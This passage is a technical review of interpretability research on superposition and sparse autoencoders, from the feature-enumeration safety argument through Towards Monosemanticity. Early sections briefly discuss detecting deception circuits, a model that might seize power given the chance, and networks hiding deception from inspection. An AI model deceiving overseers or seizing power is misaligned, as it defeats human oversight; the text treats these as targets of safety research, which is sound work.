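Testing only shows how a model behaves on the inputs it is tested on. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, points out that machine learning normally deals with average performance over a known range of inputs, whereas a claim that a model never does something must also hold in the worst case and on unfamiliar inputs. A list of features might cover those inputs because, if the superposition hypothesis is right, every input produces some combination of the same features. A thousand features that are each on or off can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, but researchers would only have to interpret the thousand features. With a complete list, they could check every feature and the weights between them, and perhaps show that circuits of a certain kind don't exist. The list would also include features that nobody had thought to look for.

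Showing that a model has no feature for deception would not be enough, because a model that represents the world well has to represent deception, for example to follow the plot of a crime novel. Elhage and colleagues concede this in a footnote and suggest a subtler claim, that none of the features for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. Listing the features is then only a first step, because someone still has to trace what each relevant feature does.

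### Why superposition blocks the list

Two methods of listing features work only without superposition. In a layer whose features line up with neurons, researchers could go through the neurons one by one. In the residual stream, where single dimensions have no special meaning, they could find one feature's direction, remove it from the activations, and look for the next in what remains.

Removing directions one at a time fails when, for example, three features share two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another. Removing the first direction leaves a single line, along which the other two features point in opposite directions. Removing either of those also removes the other, so the procedure runs out of dimensions after finding only two of the three features.

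Simpler methods also become unreliable. To check a text for manipulation, a researcher might measure how closely the model's activations resemble those on known examples of manipulation. But unrelated features can have overlapping directions, so high similarity may not indicate manipulation.

A researcher who knew all the directions could reverse the compression. In the same three-feature example, suppose the second feature is active at 0.8 and the others are at zero. Because the three directions add up to zero, strengths of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 would produce exactly the same activation. If features are sparse, a single active feature is much more likely. Compressed sensing applies this reasoning to many features at once, and turns a layer's activations into those of a larger layer with one neuron per feature. Elhage and colleagues call this "unfolding". Conversely, anyone who has the unfolded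 layer can list the features by going through its neurons. They therefore treat listing and unfolding as equivalent, and call any method that does either a solution to superposition.

Elhage and colleagues also considered the easier option of describing a layer only on a narrow range of inputs, such as legal contracts. In the toy networks, features that often occurred together tended to have perpendicular directions, so an ordinary set of perpendicular directions might describe the layer well on those inputs. They judged this insufficient because a claim about safety has to hold on all the inputs a model might receive, including kinds absent from its training data. A direction that tracks one feature in contracts may track another in computer code. By this standard, no number of studies like the one on indirect object identification would be enough.

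### Objections and replies

Olah described the plan as vague, highly speculative and quite likely to fail. Others thought it would fail even if researchers overcame superposition. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) called it doomed from the start, arguing mainly that no feature is dangerous in itself. For example, a feature that responds to guns may only show that the model can recognise a gun.

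The footnote about circuits partly answers this, because studying circuits means looking at what a feature leads to rather than what it responds to. Segerie dismisses the version with circuits too quickly as the same plan under another name, but some of the other objections in the post also apply to circuits. Dangerous properties are often broad abilities, such as hacking or awareness of one's own situation, and a model builds these from features it needs for ordinary work, such as those for the date or what its user wants. Part of a harmful process can also lie outside the network, as when a model looks up instructions and follows them. To rule out deception, researchers would have to specify which arrangements of circuits amount to it, and Elhage and colleagues did not say how.

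Segerie also quotes the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who describes a model that might seize power if it had the opportunity, but may have no plan to do so. If the model has never had such an opportunity, it need not have prepared for one, just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for the jungle. A complete description of the model would include the general reasoning that could produce a plan to seize power, but that reasoning would look much like the reasoning behind its useful work.

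A more basic difficulty is that there is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not commit to any. Without a settled definition, there is no clear test of whether a list is complete, and a guarantee about all features is worth little if some may be missing. In early work with sparse autoencoders, Cunningham and colleagues found that using more features per activation gave steadily more accurate reconstructions, with no obvious place to stop. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide activations into features. Later catalogues of features in large models were also far from complete.

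In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), Stephen Casper argued that researchers should judge interpretability by whether it helps engineers with real problems. He doubted that it would produce reliable statements about what a network always or never does, because tiny changes to an input regularly cause unexpected behaviour. The toy model's vulnerability to adversarial examples supports this objection, because interference between features caused that vulnerability. A list of features and their circuits describes an idealised network without interference, but a guarantee about the real network would have to cover the interference too.

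One commenter on Segerie's post also objected in principle, arguing from the theory of computation that working out what an arbitrary circuit does takes time exponential in its number of inputs. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that a network could hide deception so well that no practical method would find it, but argues that training produces a special class of algorithms, which are unlikely to be hidden as thoroughly as theory allows. This is a reasonable answer to a claim of impossibility, though it doesn't show that any existing method works.

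The AI researcher Richard Ngo rejected Segerie's whole approach. He thought it wrong to demand a worked-out use from new science, since nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Segerie answered that this argument would justify any line of research. Ngo's point is a good reason to study superposition, but it does not support the enumeration argument, which is a claim about one particular use. Another commenter noted that Segerie had not discussed problems that nobody has thought of, which are where a complete list would have the clearest advantage over testing. Segerie later became more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, but still saw big problems with them.

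Even a complete list might be too long for anyone to use. Olah hoped features would turn out to be organised, like the entries in a large database. For example, some language models have a family of neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. People could study such a family as a whole instead of studying each neuron in it.

### Three ways to undo superposition

Elhage and colleagues saw three possible approaches: train models without superposition, find the features of an ordinary model after training, or change training slightly so that the features are easier to find afterwards.

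*Toy Models of Superposition* removed superposition from its toy networks by adding a penalty λ‖*h*‖₁ to the loss, where ‖*h*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the hidden activations and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network then dropped its less important features, and its loss went up. Training on adversarial examples also reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the adversarial changes were 80% as large as the inputs. Liu and colleagues later controlled the amount of superposition in toy networks with weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small.

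A language model that gave every rare feature its own neuron would need far more neurons. Elhage and colleagues observed that language models had information about several of them, although their names surely made up less than one in a million tokens of training text. The researchers saw a possible solution in mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each token. If a model computed only its active neurons, splitting a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones would take no extra computation. Even a model that performed poorly would be useful for research if it had no superposition, because its features would be known and researchers could use it to check other methods.

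Finding the features after training leaves the model's performance alone. The task is to take a table *H* of activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and approximate it as

*H* ≈ *AB*

where each row of *B* is a feature's direction and *A* records how active each feature is on each input. *A* has to be sparse, and *B* has more rows than the layer has neurons. This is the sparse coding that Arora and colleagues had applied to word embeddings. For a large language model, *H* could have millions of columns and billions of rows, and there might be a thousand times as many features as neurons. Nobody would know the right number of features in advance. The features would also be "virtual neurons" that do not correspond to any physical part of the network.

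The argument for the mixed approach is that training should settle on the amount of superposition that minimizes the loss. The loss curve is almost flat near its minimum, so reducing superposition slightly should barely raise the loss, and might make the remaining features easier to find.

### Softmax linear units

Anthropic had tried to change the network first. Three months before the toy-model paper, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that MLP neurons apply to their inputs with

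SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with larger numbers getting larger shares. The softmax linear unit multiplies each neuron's input by its share. If one neuron has an input of 4 and three others have 0, the output stays close to (4, 0, 0, 0). If all four have an input of 1, each output falls to 1/4. The function therefore preserves a feature that relies on one neuron and shrinks a feature spread over many, which should push features to line up with neurons.

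Used alone, the SoLU activation function made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. They then compared neurons from the new models and ordinary ones at five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). For each model, they examined 60 neurons without knowing which model they came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

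In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it was 42%, compared with 33% for the ordinary model, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance.

The researchers also found signs that LayerNorm was allowing superposition to return. If a feature is spread over many neurons, the new function shrinks all its activations, but LayerNorm can scale them up again. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and unblinded, but it suggests that the new models had some features moved onto single neurons and others into small activations. The features in small activations would be even harder to find, because anyone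 who looked only at the strongest activations would miss them. The team later lost confidence in its measure for this reason, especially for models trained in a way that makes strong activations look easy to interpret.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

After the toy-model paper, Anthropic's researchers tried harder to train models without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that they forced activations to be sparse, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but many neurons were still polysemantic.

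They explain the result with a single neuron that is either on or off. The input always has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is followed by its own token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token.

Suppose the neuron is active only for A. When it is on, the model predicts A's token with certainty and the loss is zero. When it is off, which happens three quarters of the time, the model spreads its prediction over three tokens and the loss is ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is active for both A and B, two tokens remain possible whether it is on or off. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, so the model does better with the polysemantic neuron.

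| Neuron active for | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.50 |

The advantage grows with the number of features. Suppose ten neurons, exactly one of them active at a time, represent 100 equally common features. If nine neurons represent one feature each and the tenth represents the remaining 91, the loss is 0.91 × ln 91, or about 4.10. If each neuron represents ten features, the loss is ln 10, or about 2.30.

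Squared error, which the toy networks used, does not reward this sharing. In the four-feature example, the error is the same whether the neuron serves one feature or two, and Bricken and colleagues note that it can favour a dedicated neuron if some features matter more than others. The toy experiments therefore did not reveal the problem. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to a model's design could not make a language model fully monosemantic. The example is highly simplified, but it fits what they saw in their trained models. It also undermines the original strategy's assumption that, without superposition, researchers could list a model's features by going through its neurons. A neuron that is active for both A and B would not show that they are separate features.

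### A return to sparse training

Researchers at OpenAI revived the idea of training for interpretability in a different form. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set most of a model's weights to zero during training, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. They then removed every part of the model that each task did not need. For simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, the remaining circuits were small enough for people to follow step by step.

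Sparser weights made the models easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny number by the standards of commercial systems. They also chose their tasks by hand, so the work explains selected behaviours rather than listing every feature.

In 2023, Anthropic focused on finding features after training. By May, its *Circuits Updates* (2023) included a report on using dictionary learning, also called sparse coding, to address superposition.

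## The first sparse autoencoders on small language models

Researchers outside Anthropic also turned to dictionary learning, which was based on a much older idea. In December 2022, three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*, a team at the AI safety company Conjecture published promising results on artificial data. By September 2023, a group that one of them supervised had applied the method to small public language models.

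### Dictionary learning, from photographs to BERT

Dictionary learning is named after the set of directions it finds, the dictionary. An influential version came from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) tried to explain why many cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. They cut patches 16 pixels square from ten photographs of natural scenery and described each patch as a weighted sum of 192 learned patterns. Their algorithm minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that was higher when many patterns contributed. It alternated between finding the best weights for each patch and adjusting the patterns to reduce the remaining error.

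Most of the learned patterns looked like short edges, similar to the cells' preferred stimuli. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, gave patterns that covered the whole patch and rarely resembled what any known cell prefers. Olshausen and Field also made artificial images from known patterns, and their algorithm recovered those patterns even when they were not perpendicular. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) examined dictionaries with more members than the data have dimensions, the kind superposition requires.

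Yun, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to BERT, a 12-layer language model, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). They objected that the usual method, training classifiers to detect known properties such as parts of speech, can only confirm structure that researchers already expect. They learned a single dictionary from all the layers' activations, reasoning that each layer adds to the same running sum.

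One direction responded to the word "left". At the input, its strongest activations included several senses of the word, such as departing and the left hand, but by layer 4 they included only departing. A classifier using only this direction's activation could tell the verb from other uses of "left" about as well as a version of BERT fine-tuned for the task (96.5% against 96.3% on a standard accuracy measure). Another direction responded to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, a pattern the researchers had not expected.

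Yun and colleagues aimed to describe everything BERT represents, rather than one behaviour. However, they reported only selected directions, judged them mostly by their strongest activations, and did not test whether BERT used them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method used on BERT solves a separate optimisation problem for every activation, which takes hundreds of steps. A sparse autoencoder replaces this with a small neural network that estimates all the coefficients in one pass. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder has a wide middle layer in which only a few units are active at a time, whereas many other autoencoders compress the input through a narrow middle layer.

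In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, the two steps are

- the encoder, *c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)
- the decoder, *x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c* = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*f*ᵢ

Here *x* is an activation from the language model, and each row of the table *M* is one feature's direction *f*ᵢ. The encoder measures how far *x* points along each direction, adds a bias, and sets negative results to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient *c*ᵢ and adds up the results. Training adjusts *M* and *b*, and leaves the language model alone, to minimise

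‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α*‖*c*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, a chosen number *α* times the sum of the coefficients. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients.

Suppose a model stores four features in two dimensions, as two opposite pairs. Feature A is active at 3 and feature D at 2, so the activation is 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, −1) = (3, −2). An autoencoder with the correct directions and zero biases processes this activation as follows.

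| Feature | Direction | Overlap with (3, −2) | Coefficient after ReLU | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | (3, 0) |
| B | (−1, 0) | −3 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| C | (0, 1) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| D | (0, −1) | 2 | 2 | (0, −2) |

The autoencoder has recovered the values of four features from two numbers. As in the toy networks, this works only because few features are active at once, and negative biases can remove the small false readings that overlapping directions cause. In practice, Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoders always learned negative biases.

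The L1 penalty makes these values too small, an effect known as shrinkage. If *α* is 1, the exact answer has no reconstruction error and a penalty of 5. Lowering both coefficients by 0.5, to 2.5 and 1.5, adds an error of 0.25 + 0.25 but cuts the penalty to 4, so the total falls to 4.5. In this example, the best coefficient for an active feature is *α*/2 below the true value, and a feature weaker than *α*/2 disappears. Later designs, TopK and JumpReLU, limit how many features are active without penalising the size of their activations.

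Researchers actually want to keep L0 low, where L0 is the average number of features active on one token. The token in the example contributes 2 to that average, whatever the two values are. L0 is hard to train on directly because it changes in jumps, so a small adjustment to the weights usually leaves it unchanged. L1 changes smoothly, and lowering it usually leads to fewer active features. Reconstructing an activation of (3, 4) gives an L1 of 5 if one feature points in exactly that direction, but 7 if the autoencoder has to combine two features that point along the axes.

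The sparsity penalty can make an autoencoder learn the wrong features. If two independent features often occur together, the autoencoder can lower its penalty by learning a unit for the combination. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) reports that this happened in toy models and largely persisted even when 75% of the training examples contained only one feature.

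A dead feature is a unit that never activates. Its ReLU always outputs zero, so training provides no gradient to adjust it, and it usually stays dead. A dictionary can therefore have far fewer useful features than its nominal size.

### From artificial data to a public model

An autoencoder could reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tested for this problem on artificial data with known features. According to Robert Huben's *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023), the features were 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

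Sharkey and colleagues measured success by matching each true feature to the most similar learned direction and averaging the similarities. To their slight surprise, the autoencoder recovered nearly all the features with penalties *α* from about 0.03 to 0.3 and dictionaries from one to eight times as large as the true number of features, though larger dictionaries needed a larger penalty. If the penalty was too low, the autoencoder reconstructed its inputs accurately but learned the wrong features, so low reconstruction error is not enough to show that a dictionary is correct.

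The true features of a language model aren't known, so the researchers looked for indirect signs that a dictionary was correct. On the artificial data, dead features appeared once the dictionary or the penalty was too large. Dictionaries of different sizes also tended to agree when both were large enough, because they had to match the same true features to be correct. The researchers then trained autoencoders on an MLP layer of a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features. Even the largest had no dead features, which the researchers took as very weak evidence that the model, whose residual stream has 256 dimensions, had more than 100,000 features. If larger models had proportionally as many, extracting their features might cost more than training them.

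Sharkey later regretted giving the figure, because readers gave it too much weight, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. The artificial data were also easy for the method, since every data point was a sum of a few fixed directions, with no noise. The report's list of reasons the language model might behave differently included noise and the possibility that real models have no such consistent directions.

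The team next used a much smaller model, a transformer with a residual stream of only 16 dimensions. In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge describe this work from early 2023 and give short labels for a random sample of 31 features. Some labels are precise, such as commas after numbers, or the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" and "Dr". They marked six features as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, including one that responded both to equations and to words about the brain.

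Other researchers soon repeated the experiments. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) reproduced the results on artificial data and mentions two other replications, one of them by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. The same researchers then moved to small transformers with 32 residual dimensions, and in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* they report many more than 32 features that closely matched features in larger dictionaries. By July, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2023) had applied the method to an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a public model that other groups could study.

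### Scoring features with another language model

People can label 31 features by hand, but they can't label many thousands that way. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) had introduced an automatic method for explaining neurons. GPT-4 receives passages of text with a neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation, such as "legal terminology". A language model then uses only this explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a useless explanation. The OpenAI team released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

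Cunningham and colleagues used this method to compare sparse autoencoders with other ways of choosing directions. They studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions, and trained dictionaries from half to eight times that size. Each dictionary took less than an hour to train on a single graphics processor. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote an explanation from five fragments of web text with strong activations. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the activations on ten more fragments, five with strong activations and five chosen at random.

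The main comparison tested autoencoder features against single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, PCA, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent. It covered 150 features of each kind in every layer of Pythia-70M, using dictionaries with twice as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. The autoencoder features scored far higher than all the alternatives in the early layers, but their lead shrank in later ones. ICA did about as well in layer 4, the second to last, and the autoencoder had hardly any advantage in the final layer. The researchers suggested that late features may be more complex, or easier to describe by their effect on the output, which the scoring method did not measure.

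Features from dictionaries smaller than the residual stream scored about as high on interpretability as features from large ones, though larger dictionaries explained more of each activation. High interpretability scores alone therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found more features than the residual stream has dimensions.

A high score does not guarantee that a feature is monosemantic. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The explanation that scored 0.57 covered the number 5 but also, more weakly, personal names and some nouns.

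*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* (2023), from an earlier stage of the project, describes a further problem that mixing strong and random fragments can cause. Some single dimensions of the residual stream stay highly active throughout a passage full of numbers. The explanation "numeric values, sequences, and lists" scores well because it distinguishes such passages from random ones, even though it doesn't identify which tokens within the passage have the highest activations. In that test, the autoencoder features scored no better than single dimensions on the mixed fragments, but they did better on strong fragments alone and on random fragments alone. In the final study, they also beat the alternatives on random fragments alone, although the scores were much lower.

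Later work gives more reasons for caution. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited OpenAI's explanations for GPT-2. For the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons, only 64% of the activations that the explanations predicted actually occurred. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that autoencoders get broadly similar scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so some interpretable features must come from patterns in the text itself rather than from anything the model learned. This result does not undermine the comparison with PCA and ICA, because all the methods used activations from the same model.

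EleutherAI, the research group that produced the Pythia models, later estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

### Testing the dictionary on indirect object identification

The explanation scores measure how well people or models can describe what activates a feature, but they don't show whether the language model uses the feature. To test that, Cunningham and colleagues used indirect object identification, the task for which Wang and colleagues had found a circuit of 26 heads. They measured how many features they had to change to make the model act as if the sentence contained a different name.

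They used Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, and focused on one near the middle. The original sentence might be "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which calls for "Bob". A second sentence replaced "Bob" with "Vanessa". The researchers ran the model on the second sentence and recorded the activation *c̄*ⱼ of every dictionary feature at each token. They then ran it on the original sentence, where the features had activations *c*ⱼ, and changed the residual stream to

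*x*′ = *x* + Σⱼ (*c̄*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ)*f*ⱼ

with the sum covering only a selected set of features. Each selected feature received its value from the "Vanessa" sentence, and the rest of the residual stream stayed as it was. If a few features carry the information about who gets the snack, changing those few should be enough to make the model predict "Vanessa".

This is activation patching with dictionary features in place of attention heads. The researchers measured the remaining gap as the KL divergence between the model's patched predictions and its predictions on the "Vanessa" sentence, which is zero if the two match. The search algorithm by Conmy and colleagues ordered the features so that each additional change usually narrowed the gap, averaged over 50 examples, as much as possible. The researchers then repeated the procedure with PCA directions.

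Reaching the same KL divergence required changing fewer autoencoder features than PCA directions, and the total change to the residual stream was smaller. In this sense, the dictionary located the behaviour more precisely. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty (*α* = 0) did not have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible.

The dictionary also had the disadvantage that changing every feature did not fully reproduce the "Vanessa" activation. Changing every PCA direction does, because the full set of directions can rebuild an activation exactly. An autoencoder leaves part of each activation unexplained, and patching keeps that part from the original sentence. The resulting gap was larger for dictionaries with a stronger sparsity penalty, whose reconstructions were less accurate.

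This is better evidence that the features affect the model's behavior than any explanation score, because the researchers changed the features and measured the result. But the evidence is narrow, since it covers one task, includes PCA as the only established method for comparison, and depends on how many features were changed rather than on whether anyone can interpret them.

Cunningham and colleagues examined a few features to connect what activated them with how they affected the model's output. One was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it from the residual stream mainly lowered the logit of "s", the token that follows in "let's" or a possessive. Other features responded to the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". The researchers found these features by searching for ones that were active on an apostrophe, so the examples show that the dictionary can contain such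 features, not that they are typical.

The dictionaries also missed a lot of the information in the activations. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so this is a large drop in performance for a change to a single layer.

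Sparse autoencoders had even more trouble with MLP layers, where polysemantic neurons had blocked earlier circuit research. Beyond the early layers, many features were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many features as the layer had neurons, sometimes fewer than half were active enough to interpret. That left fewer usable features than neurons, whereas the superposition hypothesis predicts more.

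### A general list, judged by one behaviour

Cunningham and colleagues meant their dictionary to cover whatever a layer represents, and they trained the autoencoder without specifying which features to find. But one of their two main tests used a behaviour they chose because others had already studied it. A dictionary could do well on that test and still lack the features behind thousands of other behaviours. The researchers expected the result to carry over to similar tasks, since the training had not favoured this one, but they acknowledged that this needed more work.

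Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. In *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic say there is no gold standard for a dictionary's quality, and use the training loss as a substitute. But the loss measures only how accurately and sparsely a dictionary rebuilds activations. Sharkey has since argued that sparse autoencoders probably divide activations more finely than the model does, which a low loss would not reveal.

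Later papers developed both kinds of test from this early work. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, judge autoencoders on specific tasks by comparing them with supervised dictionaries, which researchers build from the concepts each task is known to involve. This method still requires someone to choose a task and its concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) again uses artificial data with known features, so its results apply to language models only to the extent that the data resemble real activations.

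## Cataloguing one layer: Towards Monosemanticity

In October 2023, a few weeks after Cunningham and colleagues published their dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried to list every feature in one MLP layer. Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoders had left many dead features in MLP layers. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons.

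### Why so small a model

Researchers could already analyse one-layer transformers made only of attention heads. Adding an MLP layer gives what Bricken and colleagues call "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". A model this small probably has fewer features than a large one, so a dictionary small enough to train might cover them all. Training the model also took little compute, so the team could use 100 billion tokens, far more than usual for its size, which they hoped would give cleaner features. And because the steps between the MLP layer and the logits are almost linear, they could calculate from the weights how much each feature raises or lowers each token's logit.

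That last advantage also limits the result, because a layer that feeds almost directly into the logits is a favourable place to look for features that behave as directions. "Towards Monosemanticity" acknowledged that deeper models might differ, but cited as some reassurance the work of Cunningham and colleagues, who had found interpretable features in models with many layers.

Towards Monosemanticity trained two one-layer transformers, A and B, which differed only in their random starting weights. It then trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations, with between 512 and 131,072 features each. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features for transformer A, or eight per neuron.

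Bricken and colleagues chose an autoencoder over stronger dictionary learning methods partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot extract from its activations. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so the model can probably extract the features that the autoencoder finds.

### The Arabic-script feature

The most detailed evidence concerns four features, which respond to Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing arbitrary computer data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The researchers say they picked these four because a program can check whether a text belongs to each category. Most of the other features, such as those for text about fantasy games, have no such check.

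For Arabic script, the program gives each piece of text *s* the score

log(*P*(*s* | Arabic script) / *P*(*s*))

which is positive if *s* is more probable in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. The score is easy to estimate because Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. Bricken and colleagues used it to test whether the feature is active only on Arabic script (specificity) and whether it is active on all of it (sensitivity).

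Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% among the weakest activations to 98% among those above 5. The strong activations matter most because a feature's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation.

Sensitivity was lower, with a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and the program's output across 40 million tokens. The dictionary has several features for Arabic script, and the others cover many of this one's gaps. For example, this feature misses the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another feature is active there. When the model's vocabulary splits an Arabic character into two tokens, this feature responds to the last token and another responds to the first.

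The third test was the feature's effect on the output. The autoencoder is trained only on MLP activations, with no information about what happens after that layer, so it could learn a pattern in the text that the model never uses. Effects on the output are therefore independent evidence. The weights imply that the feature barely changes the logits of most tokens but clearly raises those of a small group, mainly pieces of Arabic characters. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The researchers also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the feature at its highest observed value, and the continuation fitted the interpretation of the feature.

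Towards Monosemanticity then checked that the Arabic feature was not just a single neuron. Only one neuron had any Arabic script among its 20 strongest examples, and it appeared in just one of them. The feature's direction draws on at least 27 neurons, and its three largest weights in magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activation correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a tiny part. This mixture fits the toy network results, since two languages rarely occur at the same point in a text and so can share neurons with little interference.

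Finally, the researchers looked for the same feature in transformer B. The closest match in B's dictionary also responds to Arabic script, and the two features' activations have a correlation of 0.91. The other three features have close counterparts too.

| Feature | Correlation with the program's verdict | Correlation with its match in transformer B |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
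| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

Some of the low figures in the middle column reflect the programs' mistakes. The DNA program looks for unbroken strings of A, T, C and G, so it rejects "TGG AGT", which contains a space, while the feature correctly responds to it. The base64 program also accepts hexadecimal numbers, for which the dictionary has a separate feature.

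As with the curve detectors in InceptionV1, several kinds of evidence support the same interpretation of each feature. But these are four features out of 4,096, and the researchers chose them because they were easy to test.

### How good is a typical feature?

To find out about the rest, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored a sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Scores went up to 14 and reflected Jermyn's confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the tokens whose logits the unit raised. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, divided into 412 ranges in all, whereas Anthropic's work on softmax linear units had drawn mainly on the strongest activations.

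The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about what the neuron represents. The difference is large, but it comes from one person's judgement of a small sample. Weak activations fitted the interpretations less well than strong ones, possibly because some learned directions are at a slight angle to the true ones.

The survey also excluded 460 of the dictionary's 4,096 features, or 11%. Of these, 168 were dead across 100 million tokens of text. That was fewer than in earlier attempts on MLP layers, and the researchers had reduced the number by repeatedly resetting dead units during training. The other 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. Bricken and colleagues found almost none of these rare features interpretable and suspected that training the autoencoder had created them.

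Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the main experiment on another one-layer model and also found many interpretable features. Features that rarely fire were a bigger problem there, making up more than half of the dictionary. Nearly all of them detected the same direction, which Nanda could not interpret. The direction also appeared with other random seeds, so it may be a real property of the model.

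For a larger sample, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude to explain each feature and then predict its activations from the explanation, as OpenAI had done for neurons. Claude did significantly better on features than on neurons. In another test, Claude used the explanation to judge whether the feature would make a given token more likely to come next. Half the tokens were ones the feature promotes and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude had seen each feature's ten most strongly promoted tokens when writing the explanations. The researchers left those ten out of the test, but it is still not entirely independent of the explanations.

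### How much of the layer the dictionary covers

A dictionary can consist of good features and still leave out much of what a layer does. Bricken and colleagues measured coverage by loss recovered:

(*L*₀ − *L*ₛ) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

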